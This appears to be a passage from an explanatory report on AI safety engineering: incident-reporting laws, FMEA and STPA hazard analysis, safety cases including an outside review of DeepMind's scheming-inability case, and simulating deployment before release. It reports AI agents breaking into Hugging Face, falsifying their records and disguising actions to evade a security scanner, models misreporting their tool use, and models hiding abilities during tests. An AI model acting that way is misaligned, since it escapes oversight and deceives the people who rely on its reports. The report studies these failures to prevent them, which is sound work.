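| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable public authority |

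Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. Article 73 will have little effect until the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply. A July 2026 amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, is at a much earlier stage. McGregor says it would define terms ranging from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and catastrophes, start with voluntary measures, and seek to establish a path to federal reporting. He expects a difficult political argument over the terms and thresholds.

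Existing reporting duties cover only a small part of what engineers would want to know. California's definition of a reportable incident includes deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would qualify only under the last of these, if at all. The OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to copy email but never ran them is even less likely to qualify, although airlines learn a great deal from comparable near misses.

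Outside researchers will also see little of what companies report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information from them, starting in 2027.

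## Hazard analysis: looking for failures before use

Engineers do hazard analysis before anything has gone wrong, ideally while the design is still easy to change. Researchers have mainly tried two established methods on AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from military projects of the 1940s, examines a system part by part. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, builds on Leveson's view of safety as a control problem.

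To see how both work, suppose an online shop has a software agent that handles complaints. The agent reads each customer's email, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes a refund and, if so, tells a payment service to send it. A supervisor sets the refund rules, approves any refund above $200 and receives a weekly total. Every night, the payment service copies the day's refunds into the order records.

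### Failure mode and effects analysis

The analysts list the steps the system performs and ask how each could go wrong. The system might skip a step, do only part of it, do too much, or do something nobody intended. For each failure mode, the analysts write down the effect, the cause and any existing check, then score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the cause is. Detection is how easily the failure could escape the checks, so a 10 means nobody would notice it.

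One row of the analysis might look like this:

| Column | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Find the customer's order | |
| Failure mode | The agent opens another customer's order | |
| Effect | The refund goes to the wrong person | Severity 8 |
| Cause | Two customers have the same name | Occurrence 3 |
| Existing check | The supervisor reads the weekly total, which rarely reveals a single wrong payment | Detection 7 |

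The risk priority number is the product of the three scores, 8 × 3 × 7 = 168, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first. For this failure, the team could make the payment service refuse a refund unless the order number and email address match. If that reduced the detection score from 7 to 2, the risk priority number would fall to 48.

The scores are only ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A misspelt name in the agent's replies might score 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which also comes to 168. A failure that could kill someone (10) but is rare (2) and fairly easy to notice (4) comes to only 80. Teams can reduce the problem by dealing with the most severe failures first, whatever the product of their scores.

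The occurrence score is also hard to choose for a new AI system. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) quotes a researcher who could not tell whether a future risk was 10 or 90 per cent likely. Multiplying such a guess by two other scores makes it look more precise than it is.

### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA starts from the outcomes that people want to avoid, called losses. For the refund agent, the shop could lose money, or customers could fail to get money they are owed. The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as "the agent pays a refund that the shop does not owe". They restate each hazard as a constraint, in this case that the agent must not pay such a refund.

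Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The supervisor controls the agent by setting rules, approving large refunds and pausing the agent, and gets requests for approval and the weekly total. The agent controls the payment service by sending it instructions, and gets information about what has happened from the order records and customers' emails.

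The analysts then take each control action and ask whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways:

| Unsafe form | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not refund a customer who is owed money |
| Wrongly given | The agent refunds an order that the shop has already refunded |
| Badly timed or out of order | The agent refunds a return before the warehouse has checked the parcel |
| Wrong duration | The supervisor pauses the agent after a fault but restarts it before anyone has fixed the fault |

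Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe action and write requirements to prevent them. In the case of the repeated refund, a customer writes in the morning about a broken lamp, and the agent refunds her. By the afternoon she has not received the money, so she writes again. The agent checks the order record, finds no refund and pays a second time.

The hazard comes from delayed feedback, even though no part has failed. The agent followed its rules, the payment service carried out a valid instruction, and the order records update overnight, as designed. A suitable requirement would be for the payment service to mark the order as soon as it accepts an instruction, and to reject a second refund for the same order. An FMEA could list "pays twice" as a failure mode of the agent, but analysts who then looked for a faulty part would not find one.

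The same questions apply to people's actions. An analyst using STPA on Waymo's remote assistance would ask what happens when a worker gives a car the wrong answer, as one did in Austin.

In STPA, analysts record which hazards each unsafe action could cause and which losses could follow, so a team can start with the actions that could lead to the worst losses. Unlike FMEA, STPA does not estimate likelihoods.

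### What trials on AI have found

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to products that generate images from text. They examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters for prompts and images, and a film-maker's use of the product to make a storyboard. They drew mainly on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such models. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

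FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes for the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. The equal totals of 47 do not show that the methods are equally thorough, because the lists were not exhaustive and the entries differ in kind. Both methods revealed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words or words used mainly by particular social groups. The product might then work less well for artists from those groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the staff who set the filtering requirements might send them to the product team too late.

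The study shows that people with modest experience can produce a long list of plausible problems in a few days, without details of the model. Its comparison of the two methods is weaker, because the same person led both analyses and could carry ideas from one to the other. Rismani and colleagues checked their entries against published research and found that some were known problems, but they could not check how many of the others would occur in a real product.

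*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) later applied STPA to three kinds of AI system. The first was a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a learning algorithm, from a Canadian project, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was again image generation for storyboards. The analysis produced nine control diagrams, and the basic steps of STPA worked for all three systems.

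Some steps needed adapting because the apparent controller is not always the real one. If a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis warning, the software in effect controls them, although its designers meant it only to advise them. Rismani and colleagues also added a type of cause that the procedure does not usually consider, in which a system's abilities change through retraining, updates or wider use and its safeguards no longer fit. Waymo's August 2025 software release, which led cars to drive past stopped school buses, is an example.

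For the most capable general-purpose models, the evidence for hazard analysis is a demonstration by one person. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) re-examined a published sketch of a safety case for an advanced AI agent. He listed 18 hazards, traced four unsafe control actions to their causes, and found human, organisational and technical causes that the sketch had not made explicit. The comparison was fairly easy for STPA, since the sketch was never meant to be complete. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

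The best evidence that STPA can prevent failures comes from ordinary software. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, looked for weaknesses in a service's reliability. Google judged that it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. Google made that judgement with hindsight, and engineers who know about an incident can more easily see how an analysis would have prevented it.

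### Why teams skip the work

In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) of Carnegie Mellon University asked people who work on complex systems how they look for hazards. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight. All eight thought considering hazards was important, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked.

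The interviewees gave several reasons. Companies outside regulated industries such as aerospace and finance had little incentive to do the work. Some avoided looking for hazards because a written record could make them culpable, much as McGregor suspects that companies avoid recording incidents. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets, which they had to update by hand and could not easily connect to changes in the product. By the time they finished an analysis, the product had often changed and they had to start again. One team usually left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

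Eight people are too few to show how common these obstacles are. People who agreed to be interviewed probably cared more about hazards than those who did not, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The interviews also predate the spread of software agents. To encourage reporting, one company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure that later happened.

In the larger interview study, from 2022, Rismani and colleagues found similar obstacles when they spoke to 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees thought both methods would usefully structure their work, but many doubted that their companies would adopt them. Companies reward product teams for launches, and a hazard analysis can delay one. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions,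 since the interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, with examples about a car tyre and a surgical technique. The doubts about incentives are more reliable than the opinions of the methods, because the interviewees knew their own companies well.

### What a list of hazards leaves open

The result of an analysis depends on where the analysts draw its boundary. In the refund example, they listed only financial losses. Suppose some customers complain that a phone charger gets dangerously hot. The agent correctly refunds them and closes each complaint. Before the shop had an agent, its staff would have read these complaints and warned the manager who can withdraw a product from sale. Now no one reads them, and the charger stays on sale. The analysts could follow every step of STPA and still miss this lack of feedback to the manager, because they drew the boundary around refunds.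 They could have found it if they had listed injury as a loss and included the manager in the diagram.

Experienced analysts also divide up the same system in different ways. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this is legitimate disagreement rather than error. A company therefore cannot treat one team's list as the only possible result.

Nobody can show that a hazard list is complete before the system is in use. A test without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a list of 50 hazards gives no bound on the number missing from it. Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate that number. If one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five would be missing. This assumes that all hazards are equally hard to find and that the teams' results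 are independent. In practice both teams will tend to miss the same obscure hazards, so the true number missing is probably higher.

General-purpose systems make the problem worse because they have no fixed list of uses. The refund agent has one job, so analysts can go through its steps, but a chatbot's developer cannot do this for everything people might ask. Several practitioners interviewed in 2022 raised this concern about both methods. In their later work on image generation, Rismani and colleagues dealt with it by analysing one use, producing and publishing a storyboard, instead of the whole platform. People can control hazards within that use through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. This approach is sensible for a company that builds a product on someone else's model, but it leaves the model's developer with an open-ended set of other uses to analyse.

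Neither method helps much in analyzing the model's internals either. A large network's functions are spread across its parameters, so analysts have to treat it as a single component.

### The competence shadow

Language models can draft a hazard analysis in minutes. Mylius sees this as a reason to use structured methods such as STPA, which divides the work into small tasks that a model can help with and a person can check. Siddique, an independent researcher, argues that AI drafts can make the final analysis worse by narrowing what the human reviewer looks for, an effect he calls the competence shadow.

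He proposes four causes. A draft suggests which kinds of hazard count, so reviewers think less about other kinds. They mostly check what is on the page, because that is easier than searching for what is missing. When they think of a hazard the AI left out, they may doubt themselves and drop it. Their managers may also give them less time because the draft appeared so quickly. For example, a reviewer of a draft about wrong payments and fraud might never ask what happens to complaints about hot chargers.

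Siddique illustrates the effect with an engineer who would find 85 per cent of the hazards alone and an AI system that would find 65 per cent. If the draft did not affect the engineer at all, together they would find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 95%.

He then assumes that the four causes reduce the engineer's ability to find missing hazards to 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 of its previous level, and multiplies them, which leaves about a tenth of it. The result is

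0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 68%,

well below the 85 per cent that the engineer would have found without help. In the same model, an engineer who makes a list first and then asks the AI for additions finds about 90 per cent.

The argument is theoretical. Siddique says his values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The conclusions are also sensitive to them. The 90 per cent figure assumes that the engineer who works first has the full time available, while the 68 per cent figure includes a 40 per cent cut in that time. With the same cut in both cases, working first gives about 67 per cent and its advantage disappears. Without any cut, the figures are 90 and 70 per cent. On Siddique's numbers, working first helps only if managers leave the engineer enough time.

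The model also implies that a sufficiently good draft does no harm. For these values, Siddique puts the threshold at 74 per cent of the hazards, but his formula gives 84 per cent. Newer AI systems may reach either figure on some tasks, but a company would struggle to confirm this without a complete list of hazards to compare the draft with.

Evidence supports parts of the argument. Psychologists have long found that people who monitor automated systems tend to rely on them too much. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Other studies he cites tested the drafts themselves. In one, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. In another, 64 per cent of a language model's answers in hazard analyses contained useful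 information. These studies used older models and measured the quality of the drafts rather than their effect on reviewers.

To measure that effect, researchers would have to give some engineers the AI's draft and others a blank page, then compare what they found in a system whose hazards were already well known. Until someone does, engineers can write their own list before looking at the AI's, a precaution that takes little effort. It also helps when two teams' lists are compared to estimate how many hazards they have missed. If both teams start from the same draft, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

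## Safety cases: arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough

A hazard analysis gives engineers a list of things that could go wrong and requirements to prevent them. Someone must then decide whether the finished system meets those requirements well enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for that decision so that other people can check them. Companies already write safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) tie a safety case's conclusion to a given operational context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument should be defensible when questioned.

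### The parts of a safety case

The top claim of a safety case is its conclusion, for example that a signalling system is safe enough for passenger trains on a particular railway line. The context defines what the claim covers, including the system's version, location and operators. The safety case divides the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and supports each one with evidence such as test results, design documents or service records.

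A safety case needs reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this reasoning, called the argument, as a separate part of the case. For example, if a model has answered 3,000 test questions without a harmful reply, that result is evidence. The statement that users will ask similar questions is part of the argument, and it needs its own evidence.

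A defeater is a doubt that would undermine a step in the argument if it proved true. It may show that a claim is false, as when a signal fails on the line, or only remove the support for the claim, as when engineers learn that their test equipment was faulty. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, aims for a case in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. If some doubts remain, whoever writes the case has to explain why the risk is acceptable. Small doubts also add up. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each of four independent steps can be only about 81 per cent sure that all four hold.

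### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the online shop wants to show that its refund agent will not lose too much money. The top claim is that the refunds the agent pays without approval will include, on average, at most $400 a month that the shop does not owe. The context is one version of the model and its instructions, complaints sent by email, and the shop's current products. Four sub-claims support it:

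| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service pays at most $200 without approval | Engineers read the rule and tried amounts around the limit | The service treats a foreign currency as dollars |
| It never refunds the same order twice | Engineers sent repeated instructions, some at the same moment | The warehouse splits an order and gives each half its own number |
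| The agent wrongly pays at most one complaint in 1,000 | It handled 3,000 past complaints without a wrong payment | Future complaints differ from past ones |
| The shop receives at most 2,000 complaints a month | Two years of records | A faulty product brings a wave of complaints |

If all four hold, the average monthly loss is at most

2,000 × 1/1,000 × $200 = $400.

The sub-claim about wrong payments depends on the tests resembling real use, but the limits in the payment service hold whatever customers write. The 3,000 past complaints were written when staff handled them. Once customers learn that an agent decides, some may send false complaints worded to persuade it. If it then wrongly pays one complaint in 50, the shop could lose as much as $8,000 a month, even though it ran the test correctly. The shop can also grade the agent only against its staff's past decisions, some of which may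 be wrong.

The shop could strengthen this step by testing the agent on recent complaints and deliberate attempts at fraud. It could also make the case depend less on the agent by having the payment service stop all unapproved refunds after the first $5,000 in a day. This would cap the daily loss at $5,000, though honest customers might have to wait on busy days.

Even a sound safety case supports only its top claim. Here that claim is about overpayment, so the case doesn't show that customers receive what the shop owes them or that anyone hears about a dangerous charger.

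### Adapting the method to machine learning

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough within a larger system. Engineers start using it after the hazard analysis, once they know which safety requirements the component has to meet. They then work through the component's requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and AMLAS provides a pattern for each stage's part of the argument.

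York's worked example is a network that detects pedestrians at a crossing. Engineers turn a requirement for the car into requirements they can measure for the network, such as how precisely it must locate a person in an image and in what lighting. They also have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for this purpose. Verification uses separate data that the developers do not see during training. Engineers who follow AMLAS therefore have to argue that the tests resemble real use instead of assuming it. The method works best when they can specify the correct output, as they can for a pedestrian's position but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

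UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to whole products, mainly self-driving vehicles. It lists the topics that a safety case must address, gives examples of common mistakes, and requires an independent assessment, but it does not tell a company what to build or how many miles to test. The National Academies describe the resulting safety case as a detailed and evolving record that covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations. If a robotaxi refers doubtful scenes to remote workers, a thorough case would need evidence about how often the workers answer correctly. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so the quality of a case still depends on the people who write and assess it.

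Lee and colleagues, who mostly work at Australia's national science agency, discuss safety cases for generative models and software agents. Traditional safety cases assume that a system has a precise specification, predictable components and a design that stays fixed after approval, but a language model has none of these. If the shop rents its agent's model from another company, that company may change the model without notice, and the 3,000 test results would no longer apply.

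Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence in published AI safety cases and offer templates for recurring problems. In some cases, there are no reliable correct answers to test the system against. The developer may then argue that the system is no worse than the process it replaces. This argument could suit the system in their case study, an AI tool that evaluates tenders for a government. But as Lee and colleagues note, nobody may ever have certified the old process. If that process is bad, an equally bad system can still pass the comparison. Their single case study illustrates the templates but cannot show whether teams that use them write better arguments.

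Parts of a large system that are acceptable alone can be dangerous together. *Safety Cases* (2024) advises developers to argue first that each subsystem, such as an agent with a classifier monitoring its outputs, is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. Developers must then make a separate argument about how the subsystems interact. OpenAI would have needed that second argument for the test in which about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

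### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

A developer who cannot list every use of a general-purpose model may argue instead that the model lacks the ability to cause a certain kind of harm. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published such an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

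1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The argument still holds if the second premise is wrong about one of the two abilities, because lacking either would be enough. It has no such backup if the first premise is wrong. If a model could do severe harm with only moderate stealth, tests showing that it lacks top-level stealth would not establish that it is safe.

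In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They read the case separately before discussing it, so that the first opinions would not influence the rest. They then built their own model of the system and worked out how it could cause harm. Two of them searched every step for defeaters, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment.

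The safety case lacked several basic definitions. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by a whole company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Gmail. DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to choose a meaning themselves: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

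They also had no documents that identified the hazards, estimated the risks and derived safety requirements from them. In established industries, engineers usually keep a hazard log, which tracks each hazard from its discovery to the requirement that addresses it and the evidence that the requirement works. DeepMind may have such records internally, but without them an outsider can check the argument about scheming and cannot tell which other dangers the company considered.

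The case had no expiry conditions either. According to the model card, a test result below DeepMind's alert threshold also covers models developed before the next regular test. Yet the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, many of which companies deliberately improve because those abilities make a product more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to state which observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

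The reviewers' most important objection concerns the first premise, which DeepMind supported by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They found little evidence for this and offered two counter-examples in which nobody needed stealth to cause such harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

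The CrowdStrike example is a good one because, although it was an accident, a scheming model with access to the same kind of update might also need to get only one bad change accepted. Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it does not refute the claim under their definition.

The reviewers then judged the test evidence by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without a dangerous ability has a 95 per cent chance of failing a set of tests. A model with the ability might still fail 60 per cent of the time, because the tests differ from real use or because it hides what it can do. Someone who began with even odds should then be only

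0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent

sure that a model that failed lacks the ability. Barrett and colleagues considered any such numbers too subjective to report. In words, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on DeepMind's tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. As in the refund case, most of the confidence disappears at the step from the test to use.

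Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether the company had used it for one or had written it only as research. They had little contact with DeepMind, though it commented on a draft. Bloomfield helped create the method they applied, and some of their complaints are about departures from its conventions. The missing definitions, however, are a problem under any method, because a reader cannot judge whether a system is safe without knowing what the system is. Barrett and colleagues see the gaps as typical of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing a case that outsiders could examine.

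### Safety cases for training

Most of the agents involved in the break-in at Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", which OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

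Much of the advice is about the evidence a safety case would need. Developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. They should also store agents' records where nobody can alter them, which would make it harder for agents to falsify the record, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

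OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz does not know whether the plan would be enough, but thinks that carrying it out fully would put the company far ahead of current practice.

The guidelines are a plan for building safety cases, and other OpenAI statements come closer to requiring evidence before training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and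 again before public release. Twelve days later, the company proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

A safety case written before training cannot include tests of the model, which does not exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models, smaller training runs and tests of the containment. During the August pause, OpenAI sensibly trained and tested at a smaller scale, but the larger model may behave differently in the respects that matter most. The developer would therefore need to specify in the case which observations during the run would lead it to stop training. OpenAI also conducts its safety reviews internally, with possible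 oversight by a board committee, so outsiders could check the reasoning only if the company published it.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Leveson has long made this objection to safety cases, and the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006 supports it. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct because of a decades-old design flaw.

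BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, after 30 years of successful flying. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and a further 30 per cent unclassified.

AI developers face a similar temptation when a release date is near. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that building an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who defends safety cases and expects most of their benefit to come from clearer thinking. For example, they made him think about failures too rare for tests to catch. This benefit is real, but it depends on writers wanting to find such gaps, and those who wrote the Nimrod safety case did not.

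The usual remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice and began by trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. But the Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the case without checking it properly. An independent reviewer needs access to the documents, time to study them and enough authority to delay a release. Barrett's team had time but lacked the access and the authority. METR has worked more closely with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports.

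Reviewers may also have too little time. The DeepMind review took three months for a single round of comments, whereas OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers would have to start during development to keep up. People who try to prove a system unsafe can also develop the opposite bias, towards finding it unsafe, which may be how the Knight Capital example got past six people.

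A strict reviewer will sometimes reject a safe system. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* points out that people may think there is an 80 per cent chance that scheming is not a problem and still be unable to show that a particular model is fine. A missing or unconvincing safety case is therefore only weak evidence that the system is dangerous. But without a convincing case, the company has no grounds for asking others to accept the risk, and this matters more as the possible harm grows.

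### Defining the boundary, domain and harm for a capable agent

Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that anyone who applies safety assurance methods to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. Better reviewers could not solve this problem. Long's account of safety assurance begins with three things that practitioners have to define: the system's boundary, its operational design domain and harm.

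Designers who draw the boundary too narrowly leave out risks they are responsible for, as with the hot chargers, while those who draw it too widely have to answer for things they cannot control. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* counts an agent's objective, prompts, memory, data, tools, credentials and fellow agents as part of the system, and notes that a change to any of them can change the risk. The list is long, but the shop can write one for its refund agent. Drawing the boundary becomes seriously difficult when an agent can add to the list itself. In the Hugging Face attack, a boundary drawn around a single agent and its assigned tools would soon have been wrong. Containment can keep the boundary fixed, but the safety case then depends on the containment working.

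Long's point about the operating domain is the strongest of the three. A robotaxi company can at least list streets, speeds and weather, but a chatbot has no fixed list of uses, and an agent with a broad goal chooses many of its own tasks. Long adds that safety cases usually cover intended use and leave out hostile use. That division works when the hostile person is outside the system, but it is much less clear for an agent that disguises its actions to get past a security scanner, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

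Harm is easier to define. Barrett and colleagues gave a workable definition of "severe harm" in one sentence, and deaths and financial losses remain measurable however capable the agent is. Gradual damage is harder to include. The DeepMind reviewers describe how a model, or staff who rely on it too much, could weaken a company's safeguards and thereby allow a later model to do harm. Nobody is hurt when the safeguards weaken, and the first model's safety case might omit this kind of damage.

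The reviewers of DeepMind's case found the system, its environment and severe harm all poorly defined, but they treated these as details that DeepMind could and should have supplied, so their review does not confirm Long's argument. DeepMind could certainly have stated whether its case covered tools and which teams would use the model. Testing Long's stronger claim would require a developer with full access to try to write all three definitions for a broadly capable agent, and outsiders to look for behaviour that did not fit them.

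Researchers can also design a safety case that needs less precision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an agent whose training includes a debating game meant to reward honesty. One of its four main claims is that the setting tolerates some errors. This could be true when the agent makes research suggestions that people check before using, but not when it controls a power grid. The sketch also lists problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became convincing.

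Long's objection therefore applies only weakly to the refund agent or a robotaxi, more strongly to a general chatbot, and fully to agents that work for days with broad access to other systems. A developer can restrict such an agent's tools, tasks and contacts until the definitions hold, but this makes the agent less useful, and companies are building these agents largely because they can work without such restrictions.

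## Staged release, monitoring and control of changes

A safety case written before release contains predictions about how people will use a system and how often it will fail. The developer can check those predictions once people are using the system, but by then a failure can hurt someone. In a staged release, the developer expands access to the system in steps, taking each step only if the last one went well, so that it finds failures while few people are exposed to them.

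### Running a system without letting it act

A new system can first run alongside the process it will replace, with no power to act. Engineers call this shadow mode, and the silent runs of sepsis models were an example. The online shop could have its refund agent read every complaint for a month while staff continue to make the payments. Whenever the agent and the staff disagree, someone checks who was right. This tests the agent on real, current complaints, and its mistakes do no harm.

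Shadow mode misses problems that arise only when the agent's decisions take effect. The customer with the broken lamp wrote twice because her money had not arrived. In shadow mode, staff would know that they had already paid her, and the agent's second refund would be logged but not paid. People also would not send false complaints worded to persuade the agent, because they would not know about it.

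A chatbot's developer can replay old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The rate in the replay served as the forecast for the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with models of the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

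In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only some of these kinds. On those, the replay was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests 54 per cent, little better than chance, though this comparison rests on at most 27 cases. The replay's forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

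For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than a forecast that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8, but a developer cannot know beforehand which categories those will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, and calculate that a perfect copy of the service would have cut the largest error for GPT-5.4 to about 2.5-fold. The models they studied came out only months apart, so the results don't show how well a replay would work if a new ability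 changed what people ask for.

Replayed conversations largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and nearly all transcripts from conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on other systems, and running an unreleased model on those systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' replies, using the original transcript and a copy of the code. They then had a third model try to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. The test used coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and a simulation that a model can't distinguish from reality may still differ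 from it in ways that matter.

Outsiders have no access to a company's records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 63.9 per cent of the time, which is useful to an auditor with no other evidence but not accurate enough to decide a release.

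Replay also shares the limits of any sample. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Opening the system to users in stages

Suppose a system has a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 sessions. The chance that it appears at least once in a first stage of 1,000 sessions is

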